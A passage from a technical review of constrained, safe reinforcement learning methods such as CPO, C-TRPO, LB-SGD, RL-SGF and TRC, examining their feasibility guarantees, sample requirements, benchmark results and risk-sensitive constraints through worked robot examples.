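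Real updates also have a finite length. In the one-dimensional example with x log x, the budget shrinks at the rate κy, so a straight step of length h takes it from y to y(1 − κh). A step with κh = 0.2 leaves 80 per cent of the budget, but one with κh = 1.2 overshoots the limit by a fifth of the old budget, even though the continuous flow through the same point never reaches it. Milosevic and colleagues conclude that C-TRPO's policies stay feasible if δ is small and the advantage estimates are accurate enough. This is plausible, but they do not say how small or how accurate, so nobody can check the condition before a training run.

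### The bound on a practical step

For steps of finite length, Milosevic and colleagues prove a worst-case bound like CPO's:

J_C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ J_C(πₖ) + A + √(2δ_KL) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²

Here ε_C is the same as in CPO's bound, and δ_KL is the part of δ left after subtracting β times the barrier.

The paper prints this bound with 1 − γ in the denominator instead of (1 − γ)², which makes the allowance look 100 times smaller than CPO's at γ = 0.99. The difference comes only from the scale of the returns, since the paper's inequality matches CPO's if the advantages are not multiplied by 1 − γ. If the barrier uses none of δ, the allowance of 140 in the earlier CPO example becomes 1.4 on the paper's scale. The highest possible cost return on that scale is 1, so the bound still does not rule out any cost return.

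The barrier improves most on CPO's allowance when earning more reward means incurring more cost. In the two-parameter example with a budget of 0.05 and x log x, the step runs almost parallel to the limit, so the barrier takes up only 2 per cent of δ and the allowance shrinks by about 1 per cent. If reward and cost rise together, the barrier takes up nearly all of δ, and the allowance falls to less than a sixth of its original size.

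C-TRPO's predicted cost is also usually further below the limit than CPO's, so the same prediction error does less harm. This helps in typical cases but does not restore recursive feasibility, because the error can exceed the margin. Milosevic and colleagues say they did not analyse the method's behaviour with finite samples. They claim in their abstract that C-TRPO guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training, which is true of the ideal update but not of the algorithm they ran.

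### Violations in the 2025 benchmark

Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other algorithms on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks with costs. Four tasks rewarded a walking or running robot for distance and penalised high speed. The other four involved reaching goals, pressing buttons, pushing an object or driving in a circle while avoiding unsafe states. Each algorithm trained for 10 million time steps with five random seeds, and C-TRPO used the same settings on every task.

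The table shows the final reward, final cost and cost regret for C-TRPO, CPO and P3O, with a cost limit of 25. P3O is the exact-penalty method without a trust region. Each figure is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

| Task | CPO | C-TRPO | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,107 / 25.1 / 1,324 | 3,099 / 18.8 / 244 | 3,123 / 21.2 / 11 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,824 / 23.1 / 1,142 | 2,834 / 20.0 / 105 | 3,020 / 27.0 / 228 |
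| Humanoid | 5,570 / 16.2 / 117 | 5,513 / 12.2 / 186 | 5,492 / 4.2 / 0 |
| Hopper | 1,696 / 25.7 / 3,568 | 1,669 / 20.4 / 1,056 | 1,634 / 14.6 / 14 |
| Car, button | 1.1 / 33.5 / 6,067 | 1.0 / 36.8 / 6,300 | 0.2 / 40.9 / 12,134 |
| Point, goal | 20.4 / 28.2 / 2,532 | 20.9 / 29.6 / 2,460 | 5.7 / 17.1 / 1,215 |
| Racecar, circle | 29.8 / 23.1 / 2,247 | 30.3 / 21.7 / 1,466 | 0.9 / 13.1 / 1,368 |
| Point, push | 0.7 / 28.9 / 2,701 | 0.9 / 27.1 / 2,626 | 0.7 / 14.1 / 832 |

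C-TRPO had lower cost regret than CPO on six of the eight tasks and earned about the same reward. The difference is clear for the ant, the half-cheetah and the hopper, where cost regret was 82, 91 and 70 per cent lower. On the other five tasks the confidence intervals overlap, so the barrier may have made little difference there.

None of C-TRPO's cost regrets is zero, so it produced infeasible policies on every task. If each update used 20,000 time steps, a run produced 500 policies, and the cost regret for the car and buttons task averages 12.6 above the limit per policy, or half the limit. For the ant, the average excess is about 0.5. Some of the excess may come from infeasible starting policies, which no version of the guarantee covers, but the benchmark does not report those violations separately.

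C-TRPO's final cost was above the limit on three of the eight tasks, compared with five for CPO. Milosevic and colleagues describe C-TRPO as safe at the end of training because its final cost, averaged over all tasks and seeds, was below the limit.

P3O had the lowest cost regret of the three methods on six tasks, and its humanoid runs had none. Milosevic and colleagues say that P3O gives up reward for this safety. It did so on the racecar task and the point robot's goal task, where it earned only 3 and 27 per cent of C-TRPO's reward, respectively. But on the four walking and running robots, P3O earned about as much reward as C-TRPO or more, and it had lower cost regret on all but the half-cheetah. Violations can therefore be reduced without a barrier in the trust region, and on these tasks the barrier was not the best way to reduce them.

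A further experiment ran CPO and C-TRPO with and without the lower recovery threshold to separate the effect of the barrier from that of the hysteresis. Hysteresis reduced violations for both methods and slightly lowered C-TRPO's reward. C-TRPO without hysteresis still had lower cost regret than CPO with it, so the barrier itself helps.

The researchers tested the method's weak points in two experiments on the ant task. Raising β up to 1 did not reduce the reward, but higher values did, partly because the barrier estimate is noisier than the KL estimate. When they added random noise to the cost predictions, the cost regret rose with the amount of noise. This fits the theory, since the barrier can protect the policy only if the learner's estimate of where the limit lies is roughly accurate.

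### C3PO

Central path proximal policy optimisation (C3PO), a 2025 follow-up by Milosevic and colleagues, replaces the barrier with a penalty that is easier to compute. C-TRPO stays close to the central path, the sequence of solutions that a barrier method passes through as its barrier weakens. C3PO is designed to do the same with updates like PPO's, which avoid C-TRPO's calculations with H and also work when the current policy is infeasible.

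Its update is

maximise surrogate reward − κ × max(0, A − min(B, wB)), within a KL trust region

where w is a fixed number between 0 and 1 and κ is the weight of the penalty. If the policy is feasible, B is positive and the step can spend a share w of the budget without penalty. If the policy is infeasible, B is negative and the penalty applies until the step removes the whole excess. Setting w = 1 gives P3O, which penalises a step only when it goes over the limit.

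This closely imitates the barrier. The logarithmic barrier with a separate limit of 0.01 allows a step to use 13.5 per cent of the budget, so w = 0.135 sets the same cap on cost increases. Milosevic and colleagues prove that the penalised update then has the same solutions as the barrier update if κ is large enough and the step raises the predicted cost without reaching the limit.

The cap helps even when κ is too small. In the FCPO example with a budget of 0.05, a penalty weight of 0.2 let the step exceed the budget by 0.053. If 0.05 is instead C3PO's cap, set by w = 0.25 and a budget of 0.20, the same step uses about half of the budget.

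Training increases κ gradually, so early policies may violate the limit while the penalty is weak. In their introduction, the researchers claim strict feasibility during training, but they also say the method allows unsafe policies and is meant for problems where only the final policy has to be safe. The second description fits the update better, because a large enough gain in reward can always outweigh a finite penalty, and the proofs concern the solutions of the surrogate problem, not true costs.

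### CSPO and an outside test of C-TRPO

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, tested C-TRPO against a new method of their own. Constraint-sensitive policy optimisation (CSPO) is a primal-dual method that adds an extra correction whenever the policy is over the limit. If the excess is e and the cost gradient is b, the shortest parameter change that removes the excess, to first order, is

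−(e/‖b‖²) b

With e = 0.05 and b = (1, 1), this change is (−0.025, −0.025). With a smaller gradient, b = (0.1, 0.1), removing the same excess takes a change ten times as long, but a standard penalty pushes less where the cost is flatter. CSPO therefore adds αe/‖b‖² to the weight on cost, where α is the share of the excess that the correction is meant to remove. The correction is zero while the policy is feasible, so CSPO speeds up recovery but does nothing to prevent the first violation.

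Belouadah and colleagues trained CSPO and eleven other methods on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, again with five seeds, 10 million time steps and a cost limit of 25. Six of the tasks also appear in the 2025 benchmark, which allows a rough check of C-TRPO's final costs.

| Task | Cost in the 2025 benchmark | Cost in the 2026 comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 18.8 | 18.0 |
| Half-cheetah | 20.0 | 15.3 |
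| Humanoid | 12.2 | 15.9 |
| Hopper | 20.4 | 23.2 |
| Car, button | 36.8 | 34.8 |
| Point, goal | 29.6 | 24.8 |

In both, C-TRPO ends below the limit when the cost depends on a robot's speed and has more trouble when the robot has to steer around hazards. In the 2026 comparison, it ended above the limit on three of nine tasks, including the car's goal task, at 28.3, and the point robot's button task, at 28.9.

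CSPO kept its average final cost under the limit on all nine tasks and earned more reward than C-TRPO on every task except the half-cheetah. Belouadah and colleagues set α to 0.85 for the walking tasks and 0.3 for the steering tasks, and choosing it separately may have given their method some advantage.

They also counted violations during training. CSPO's average ranged from 13 on the hopper task to 123 on the ant task, and it typically took two to eight epochs, or rounds of data collection and training, to get back under the limit. These counts do not include C-TRPO, so the comparison shows that CSPO reached better final policies but not whether it had fewer violations during training.

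## What does it take to stay feasible when costs are estimated from samples?

To keep every policy feasible when costs are estimated from samples, a learner needs a safety margin at each update that covers its estimation errors. It also needs a bound, known in advance, on how sharply the cost return can change with the policy. Several algorithms are provably anytime-safe under these conditions, meaning that every policy is feasible with a stated probability. However, the proofs require far more data than the experiments used, and some of the constants they rely on can't be obtained for an ordinary neural network.

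### How a wrong estimate becomes a false premise

In the exact induction, each update starts from a feasible policy. With sampled data, the starting policy is only estimated to be feasible. Suppose the warehouse robot's true cost return is 2.8, above the limit of 2.5, but an unlucky sample gives an estimate of 2.3. The update then wrongly assumes 0.2 of slack and may accept a new policy whose true cost return is 3.0. Keeping the current policy, the fallback in the exact proof, doesn't help because that policy is also infeasible. The learner doesn't take a recovery step either, because the estimated cost return is below the limit.

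Each update estimates cost from a new batch of data, so its estimation error does not carry over to the next update. But searching many candidates for higher reward makes errors more likely to matter, because a candidate passes the cost check more easily if its cost is underestimated. Suppose the cost limit is 2.5 and 100 candidates all have a true cost return of 2.6, each with a 1 per cent chance of an estimate below the limit. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one of these infeasible candidates passes is 63 per cent, and the update may well choose it.

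### Confidence over a whole training run

A confidence of 99 per cent per update may not be enough to keep every policy feasible over a long run. If 1,000 independent updates each produce a feasible policy with probability 0.99, the probability that all of them do is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. On average, ten of the policies are infeasible.

The usual remedy is to divide the allowed risk among the updates. This works because the chance that at least one update fails is at most the sum of the individual chances, even if the updates are not independent. If the allowed risk is 1 per cent in total, each of the 1,000 updates can have a 0.001 per cent chance of failing.

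Hoeffding's inequality turns this into a number of episodes. It applies to averages of independent measurements that all lie in a known range. If each episode's cost lies between 0 and 100, the learner can rule out an underestimate of more than e, except with probability δ, after

n = (100² / (2e²)) × ln(1/δ)

episodes. For e = 1 and δ = 0.00001, that is about 57,600 episodes for a single update. Most of this is the price of precision. At δ = 0.01 the number is still 23,000, so making an error 1,000 times less likely only multiplies the data by 2.5. Measuring the cost to within 0.1 instead of 1 multiplies it by 100.

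Episodes also have to be long enough to capture nearly all of the discounted cost. If each step costs at most 1 and γ = 0.99, cutting an episode off after 917 steps leaves out at most 0.01. At that length, 57,600 episodes contain 53 million time steps, over 500 times as many as CPO used per update in its 2017 experiments. A robot that makes ten decisions a second would need two months to collect that many steps.

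Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound because it uses only the range of the costs. If their standard deviation is 5 and the learner knows this, Bernstein's inequality reduces the number of episodes needed from 57,600 to about 1,340. If the learner has to estimate the standard deviation from the same data, it needs about 4,500. The reduction is smaller when costs are usually small but occasionally huge.

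All this only measures the current policy. The learner must also bound the next policy's cost before running it. The exact update did this through the largest average advantage in any state. The algorithms below use a smoothness constant M instead, which limits how fast the gradient of the cost return can change as the parameters change. If b is the cost gradient at the current policy, a parameter change x raises the cost return by at most

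bᵀx + ½M‖x‖²

### Log-barrier steps

*Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Usmanova, As and colleagues, 2022) combines a barrier in the objective with a strict rule for the length of each step. Its algorithm, LB-SGD, uses gradient ascent on the same objective as older barrier methods, J(π) + η log B, where B is the remaining cost budget. The step direction is g − (η/B)b, where g is the reward gradient and b is the cost gradient. At η = 0.1, a unit of cost cancels 0.1 units of reward when B is 1, and 2 units when B is 0.05.

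A long step could still jump over the barrier, so the guarantee has to come from the step length. Let a be the size of the cost's slope in the direction of the step. A step of length s then raises the cost by at most as + ½Ms². The rule is

s ≤ B / (2a + √(BM))

and substituting this length shows that the cost rises by at most B/2. Every step therefore leaves at least half of the budget. With B = 0.5, a = 1 and M = 4, the longest step is 0.146 and the cost rises by at most 0.19. The rule keeps the policy feasible whatever direction the step takes, so a poor reward estimate can waste a step but cannot make it unsafe.

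With sampled data, the algorithm replaces B with a lower confidence bound and a with an upper one. If the robot's measured budget is 0.5 with an error margin of 0.3, the algorithm uses 0.2, and the longest allowed step falls to 0.069 even if a is known exactly. No step is allowed if the margin is 0.5 or more. The 57,600 episodes above give a margin of 1, so the algorithm could not update this robot's policy. Reducing the margin to 0.3 takes about 640,000 episodes.

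Usmanova and colleagues prove that all the policies in a run are feasible with the chosen probability, dividing the risk among the updates and the costs as above. They assume a first policy strictly inside the limits, known smoothness constants and known bounds on the noise. They also assume that whenever any costs are close to their limits, some direction lowers all of those costs at no less than a fixed rate. This assumption keeps the algorithm from getting stuck at the limit, where its steps would shrink to nothing.

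The number of samples grows as 1/ε⁷, where ε is the accuracy of the final answer, so halving ε multiplies the total by 128. The run needs about 1/ε³ updates, and each update needs about 1/ε⁴ samples because the budget can shrink to the order of ε, and an error in a small budget has a large effect on η/B. Usmanova and colleagues compare the total with a known lower bound of 1/ε⁴ for similar problems without constraints, and attribute the difference to the safety requirement.

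Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, apply LB-SGD to CMDPs and derive the constants from properties of the policy. Suppose the gradient of log π(a|s) never exceeds M_g in size and its second derivatives never exceed M_h. If every step's reward and cost lie between −1 and 1, then

M = (M_g² + M_h) / (1 − γ)²

is a valid smoothness constant. This is a real advance, because a designer can work out M before training for some kinds of policy, including a table of action probabilities in softmax form. But the constant is large. With M_g = M_h = 1 and γ = 0.99, M is 20,000. For a budget of 0.5, the longest step is then 0.005, even in a direction where the cost is initially flat.

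Under further assumptions about the policy class, Ni and Kamgarpour reduce the number of samples LB-SGD needs to about 1/ε⁶. They compare this with an algorithm that needs about 1/ε⁴ samples but only guarantees that the violation is zero on average over the run. Halving ε multiplies the data by 64 for LB-SGD and by 16 for the other algorithm. A third method in the comparison guarantees feasibility only for the last policy, yet needs 1/ε¹⁴ samples, so these rates partly reflect how tight each proof is. None of them is a lower bound on what the task requires.

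The rate in ε also leaves out a much worse dependence on the discount factor. With one cost, the full bound contains 1/(1 − γ)²², which is 10⁴⁴ at γ = 0.99. One reason is that the proof guarantees very little remaining budget. If M_g is 1 and the cost near the limit can always fall at a rate of at least 1, the guaranteed budget at γ = 0.99 is about 0.00001η, and the learner must be able to measure an amount that small. The bound is therefore not useful for estimating how many episodes an actual run needs.

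Ni and Kamgarpour tested LB-SGD in a small grid world, where it kept its policies feasible with step sizes it calculated from samples. A barrier method with a fixed step size and a primal-dual method also kept their policies feasible, but only after the researchers had tuned the step sizes by hand. On a physical robot, that tuning could involve running unsafe policies.

### Safe gradient flow

In Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the safety margin is part of the update problem. Their algorithm, RL-SGF, picks the parameter change x that solves

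maximise gᵀx − ‖x‖²/(2h), subject to bᵀx + ‖x‖²/(2h) ≤ αhB

where h sets the step size and αh is below 1. If h is at most 1/M, then ‖x‖²/(2h) is at least ½M‖x‖², so the left side of the condition is an upper bound on the true rise in cost. A step can therefore use at most the share αh of the budget. Making no change always meets the condition when B is zero or more, so with exact data the update is recursively feasible. (The paper defines its constant as a limit on how fast the cost itself changes, but the argument needs the limit for the gradient.)

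The earlier two-parameter policy has g = (1, 0), b = (1, 1) and a budget of 0.05. With h = 0.1 and α = 1, the condition allows parameter changes within a disc of radius 0.145 centred at (−0.1, −0.1). The best step is (0.030, −0.035), which gains 0.030 in reward, compared with 0.122 for CPO, which used the whole predicted budget. RL-SGF guarantees that the true cost rises by no more than 0.005, provided M is at most 10.

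With sampled data, the unused budget absorbs the errors. The next policy is feasible if the errors in both the cost return and its gradient are at most

[ (1 − αh)B + ½(1/h − M)‖x‖² ] / (1 + ‖x‖)

where B is now the estimated budget. In the example, with M = 4, this tolerance is 0.049. At the earlier confidence and cost range, Hoeffding's inequality asks for about 24 million episodes to measure the cost that precisely. The gradient usually needs more still, since its bound grows with the number of parameters. But because it limits the size of the whole error vector, it covers every direction the update might choose, including one that looks good only because of noise.

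If both estimates meet their conditions, the next policy is feasible with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The learner can work out the tolerance only after collecting data, so Mestres and colleagues propose collecting some episodes, checking the condition and collecting more if it fails. The check is sound for a fixed number of episodes because the error margin depends only on that number and on constants fixed beforehand. But each repeated check adds another chance of error, so after ten checks the probability of failure for one update could be as high as 20δ unless the learner also divides the risk among the checks.

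The experiments used two simulated robots that had to reach a target without hitting any of five obstacles. One robot could move in any direction and started from a feasible policy. The other had to steer and started from random parameters, which typically gave an infeasible policy. CPO limited the distance between parameters here instead of the KL divergence. The table shows the average reward over the last 100 updates and the share of policies that looked feasible.

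| Method | Free movement | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| RL-SGF | −40.0 / 99.96% | −48.0 / 99.83% |
| CPO | −41.3 / 99.88% | −61.5 / 99.72% |
| Primal-dual, multiplier starts at 0 | −53.0 / 26.68% | −60.5 / 2.17% |
| Primal-dual, multiplier starts at 4 | −55.5 / 85.37% | −60.7 / 83.28% |

RL-SGF clearly beat the primal-dual method on both counts. Its safety advantage over CPO was small. In the first task, 99.96 per cent of its policies were feasible, compared with 99.88 per cent for CPO, which means about one and two infeasible policies per run of 1,500 updates. These percentages are also computed from estimated costs, so they count a policy as feasible if its estimated cost met the limit, even if its true cost did not.

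The runs were well outside the conditions of the theorem. In the first task, an episode's cost return can reach about 32, while the budget can never exceed about 0.32. For a small step at δ = 0.01, the condition on the cost estimate alone requires at least 360,000 episodes per update, but the experiment used 100. Even with 10 episodes, fewer than 0.4 per cent of policies looked infeasible, and with 400 none did. Mestres and colleagues suggest that their bound may be conservative for this task, which seems right. These results therefore support the update rule, but they do not come from the probability guarantee.

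### Reusing earlier episodes

If each update needs thousands of episodes, reusing data from earlier policies can reduce the number of new episodes required. In *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) extend their method to do this and to handle several costs. The new algorithm, RSGF-RL, also lets the designer choose the coefficient of the squared step length in the cost condition. A larger coefficient gives shorter steps and leaves more room for errors.

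The algorithm estimates the current policy's cost from old episodes by multiplying each episode's cost by a weight. To get the weight, it divides the current policy's probability of each action by the old policy's, then multiplies these ratios together. The estimate is correct on average, but a product of many ratios can become very large. The theory therefore assumes that every policy gives every action a probability above some ν > 0, so the weight of an episode with T actions is at most 1/νᵀ.

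Under this bound, adding old data can weaken the guarantee. Suppose episodes have ten actions, ν is 0.4, and the learner adds 1,000 old episodes to 1,000 from the current policy. The weights of the old episodes could be as high as 9,500, so under the bound the combined data are worth less than a single new episode. Mestres and colleagues also prove a better bound for policies whose parameters are close together. If policy updates are small enough to keep every weight below 1.01, the same 2,000 episodes are worth about 1,980 new ones, so recent data can be reused.

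The minimum probability also limits how safe a policy can be. If ν is 0.01 and one of the warehouse robot's actions is to turn into the hazard zone, even its safest policy takes that turn more than once in every 100 opportunities, on average. If the cost limit is strict enough, no policy in the class is feasible.

For a run of H updates with q costs, the theorem guarantees that all policies are feasible with probability at least 1 − 2qHδ, provided each update has a solution and enough episodes. With one cost and 1,000 updates, limiting the chance of failure to 1 per cent requires δ = 0.000005. This is half the earlier value because the estimates of both the cost and its gradient can be wrong. Like RL-SGF, the algorithm can also return to a feasible policy with high probability after a mild violation. The log-barrier method cannot do this because its barrier is undefined above the limit.

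### Learning a model

The methods so far take new measurements for each policy, but a learner that models the environment can reuse one set of measurements for every policy. In the two-state warehouse task, where the robot drives fast with probability p, the only unknown is q, the chance that a fast drive ends in the hazard zone. Its true value is 0.1. If the robot records 5,760 fast drives, then by Hoeffding's inequality, q is at most 0.02 above the measured rate with probability at least 0.99.

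If the measured rate is 0.10, the learner assumes q = 0.12 and accepts only policies that are feasible for that value. This limits p to 0.286 rather than the true limit of 0.344, so the robot gives up some speed. But a single bound on q applies to all later policies, so the risk of error does not have to be divided among 1,000 updates. Measuring each policy's cost return to within 0.05 instead would take about 52,000 episodes per update.

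Ni and Kamgarpour mention methods of this type, known as constrained upper confidence reinforcement learning, that stay feasible during training and are proven to converge. Some assume the learner already knows the transition probabilities, while others learn them for tasks of a fixed length. The saving depends on the model having the right form. If fast driving is more dangerous on a wet floor and the model has no variable for wetness, the bound on q can be wrong no matter how many drives the robot records.

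Another option is to model the cost return directly as a function of the policy's parameters. SafeOpt does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and an error margin at every point. It tries only parameters that are safe according to the model, and it can find the best policy overall, but the amount of data it needs can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. A variant called LineBO searches along one direction at a time. On a test problem with 20 parameters, Usmanova and colleagues found that LineBO took 1,038 seconds and LB-SGD took 2.7 seconds for the same number of measurements.

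For a large neural-network policy with about 588,400 parameters, they combined LB-SGD with LAMBDA, an algorithm that learns a model of the task from camera images and trains the policy on episodes simulated with that model. Three simulated robots had to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. To get a feasible starting policy, they first trained each robot with a large goal area and then shrank the area.

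After the switch, LB-SGD kept the cost within its limit. The costs of an augmented Lagrangian method, which is related to the primal-dual methods, rose rapidly as it relearned its multiplier. LB-SGD ended with slightly less reward. CPO, trained from scratch on each task, still exceeded the limit for all three robots after 10 million steps (100 million for the most complex robot).

This is the most encouraging result for neural networks, but the theorem does not cover it. Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge that the learned model gives biased estimates and that the noise assumptions do not hold. Simulating more episodes cannot fix the bias. If the model's expected cost return is 2.2 when the true value is 2.8, averaging a million simulated episodes gives a more precise estimate of 2.2.

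They also write that the assumption about a direction away from the limit holds automatically with a single cost, but a single cost only rules out conflict between costs. The assumption also requires the cost gradient to stay above a minimum size near the limit, which a single cost does not ensure.

### Can anyone check the assumptions for a neural network?

The designer can easily satisfy some of the assumptions. If the cost is defined as a number between 0 and 1 per time step, its discounted total has a known range, and Hoeffding's inequality applies regardless of which network chooses the actions. If there are finitely many actions, the designer can also enforce a minimum probability for each one by mixing in some random behaviour.

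A feasible first policy is harder to obtain. Sampling can confirm that a policy is feasible, but only by running it on the robot, so the designer needs some other reason to trust it beforehand. If the robot trains first on an easier version of the task, as in the LAMBDA experiment, the designer still needs a reason to trust the first policy it runs there.

The smoothness constant is the main obstacle. Ni and Kamgarpour's formula needs bounds that hold for every state and all feasible parameters. In a network with several layers, the effect of changing one layer's weights grows with the weights in the other layers, so no finite bound exists unless the designer limits the weights. RSGF-RL already caps the overall size of the parameters, for a different reason. With such a cap and smooth activation functions, one can derive a bound layer by layer, but each layer's factor multiplies the others.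 If each of four layers can magnify a change by at most 10, the bound allows a magnification of 10,000, even if no real input comes close. The permitted steps would then be far too short for useful training.

In practice, people estimate the constant. Usmanova and colleagues consider this feasible for networks with smooth activation functions, which the LAMBDA experiment used. But smooth activations show only that the network's own outputs are smooth, and an estimate can be too low. In the log-barrier example with a budget of 0.5, the rule used M = 4 and allowed a step of 0.146. If M is really 40, that step can raise the cost by 0.575 and make the policy infeasible, even if the current policy's cost and gradient are measured perfectly.

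The method in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* has the same weakness, because it estimates its constants from sampled updates. If 1 per cent of the possible updates are dangerously steep, there is a 37 per cent chance that 100 random samples miss all of them. The guarantee depends on whether the sample includes one of these updates, and the stated confidence level does not account for that.

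Underestimating the noise causes a milder failure. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution and the learner sets its margin so that an error should exceed it with probability 0.00001 per update, but the true standard deviation is twice what it assumed. The probability is then 1.6 per cent, or about 16 errors in 1,000 updates. Some of those errors would do no harm, because a step rarely uses all the room the constraint allows. More data can also expose this mistake, whereas data from the policies already visited may never reveal a sharp bend in the cost further along.

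If no direction leads away from the limit fast enough, the step-length rule of LB-SGD still keeps the policy feasible as long as the other constants are right. But Ni and Kamgarpour show that in that case the budget can shrink to the order of e^(−1/η), which is about 0.00005 for η = 0.1. Measuring such a small budget takes so much data that the learner may have to stop where it is.

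## What kind of safety does a feasible policy have?

A feasible policy keeps its expected cost within the limit. It may still do a little harm on every run, or cause a disaster on a few, as long as the average cost is low enough. Some trust-region methods limit the cost of the worst runs instead of the average, but they rely on the same kind of approximation as CPO. Other methods search for states from which the system can stay safe forever, and their proofs usually require an environment without randomness.

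### Harm within the limit

Suppose the limit allows the warehouse robot 0.1 crashes per episode on average, and training takes 1,000 updates of 100 episodes each. If every policy is exactly at the limit, the expected number of crashes is 1,000 × 100 × 0.1 = 10,000, yet the cost regret is zero.

Collecting more data to confirm that the policies are feasible adds to the total number of crashes. If an episode contains at most one crash, using Hoeffding's inequality, we need about 14,400 episodes per update to rule out underestimating the crash rate by more than 0.02 at the earlier confidence level. Over 1,000 updates with policies at the constraint limit, the robot would crash about 1.4 million times.

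An operator who wants to limit the total number of crashes has to divide that limit by the number of episodes. Allowing ten expected crashes over 100,000 episodes means a limit of 0.0001 per episode. This is very hard to check, because a policy that crashes ten times as often still has a 90 per cent chance of completing 100 episodes without a crash.

### Rare disasters and late costs

A limit on expected cost also does not distinguish frequent small costs from rare large ones when their averages are equal. In *TRC*, Kim and Oh (2022) describe two policies whose total costs have the same mean but different variances. If the system fails once the total cost passes some high level, the policy with the larger variance fails more often.

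For example, suppose one policy makes the robot clip the edge of the hazard zone on every run, at a cost of 1 on half of the runs and 3 on the other half. Under another policy, the robot avoids the zone but crashes into a shelf on 2 per cent of runs, at a cost of 100 each time. Ignoring discounting, both policies have an expected cost of 2, so both are feasible under a limit of 2.5.

The limit slightly restricts how often disasters can happen. If costs are never negative, a policy with an expected cost of at most 2.5 can reach a cost of 100 on at most 2.5 per cent of its runs. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a cost of 100 represents.

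Discounting weakens even this restriction. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 500 with a cost of 100 adds only 100 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 0.66 to the cost return. A robot that crashes at step 500 on every run is therefore feasible, while one that crashes at step 10 on 3 per cent of its runs is infeasible because its cost return is 2.7.

Raising γ to 0.999 would increase the late crash's contribution to 61, but it would also multiply the factor 1/(1 − γ)² in CPO's allowance by 100.

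### Limiting the average of the worst runs

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst runs, such as the worst eighth at level α = 0.125. Kim and Oh's algorithm, TRC, replaces CPO's limit on expected cost with a limit on CVaR.

Estimating CVaR directly from the worst runs would leave most of the data unused. Kim and Oh instead assume that the total cost follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which gives

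CVaR = μ + kσ, with k = φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. At α = 0.125, k is 1.65. The standard deviation is 1 for the clipping policy and 14 for the crashing policy, so the formula clearly separates them.

| | Clipping policy | Crashing policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 2 | 2 |
| Mean of the worst 12.5%, true | 3 | 16 |
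| Mean of the worst 12.5%, normal formula | 3.6 | 25.1 |
| Mean of the worst 1%, true | 3 | 100 |
| Mean of the worst 1%, normal formula | 4.7 | 39.3 |

For the crashing policy, the formula predicts worse outcomes than actually occur in the worst eighth of runs, and far better outcomes than occur in the worst hundredth. Assuming a normal distribution is therefore most dangerous when the designer wants the strictest protection against rare disasters.

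To predict a new policy's CVaR, TRC needs surrogates for both the mean cost and the mean squared cost, since the variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean. Writing J̃_C and J̃_S for these surrogates, the update's cost condition is

J̃_C + k√(J̃_S − J̃_C²) ≤ cost limit

within a KL trust region. TRC also has a recovery step like CPO's, which lowers the predicted CVaR.

Kim and Oh also prove an upper bound on the new policy's CVaR under the normal assumption. The bound is the surrogate plus a penalty for the distance between the old and new policies, and it is exact when the policy does not change. An update that enforced the whole bound would therefore be recursively feasible for the same reason as the certified update. However, computing the penalty requires dividing by the standard deviation of the new policy's cost, which the learner does not know before running that policy.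 Kim and Oh drop the penalty to avoid very small steps, so the practical update can produce a policy whose CVaR exceeds the limit.

TRC was tested on three simulated robots that had to reach goals without entering hazard areas, with a limit of 0.025 on the CVaR of the violations per time step. The table shows the mean number of violations per step, then the CVaR.

| Robot | CPO | TRC |
|---|---|---|
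| Point | 0.020 / 0.058 | 0.003 / 0.017 |
| Car | 0.011 / 0.041 | 0.002 / 0.016 |
| Four-legged | 0.021 / 0.056 | 0.004 / 0.019 |

CPO's mean was below the limit of 0.025 for all three robots, but its worst runs were well above it. TRC's mean and CVaR both stayed below the limit. Kim and Oh calculated these CVaRs with the formula for a normal distribution, which TRC's own results do not fit. For the point robot, a mean of 0.003 and a CVaR of 0.017 imply a standard deviation of about 0.0085. A normal distribution with these values would give more than a third of the runs a negative number of violations, which is impossible.

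They also ran the policies trained in simulation on a real wheeled robot. TRC hit no obstacles in ten episodes, while CPO hit an obstacle in four of its ten. This is encouraging, but ten episodes without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

### Limiting the chance of a bad run

A designer may instead want to limit the probability that the cost of a run exceeds some level ℓ. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, do this without assuming a normal distribution. Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution with mean μ < ℓ and standard deviation σ:

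P(cost ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²)

If the allowed probability is ε, it is enough to require

μ + σ√(1/ε − 1) ≤ ℓ

For ε = 0.02, the square root is 7, so the mean has to be at least seven standard deviations below ℓ. If the distribution were normal, about two would be enough.

The crashing policy shows why the margin has to be so wide. The left side of the condition is 2 + 7 × 14 = 100, and the policy reaches a cost of 100 on 2 per cent of its runs, so no smaller margin based only on the mean and standard deviation would be valid for every distribution.

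If ℓ is 50, the Cantelli condition rejects this policy, although its 2 per cent probability of exceeding 50 is allowed. Unlike a limit on the probability alone, the condition accounts for how far a bad run goes over ℓ, through the variance, so a designer who worries about large crashes may welcome the extra strictness.

Tangri and Calliess call their algorithm Canary. It uses CPO's trust region and needs surrogates for the same two averages as TRC, but it obtains the squared cost by adding the cost so far, y, to the state. Without discounting, a step with cost c raises the squared total by

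(y + c)² − y² = c² + 2yc

so a step in the hazard zone counts as 1 if it is the robot's first and as 21 if the robot has already spent ten steps there. CPO's machinery can then handle the squared total as an ordinary sum of costs.

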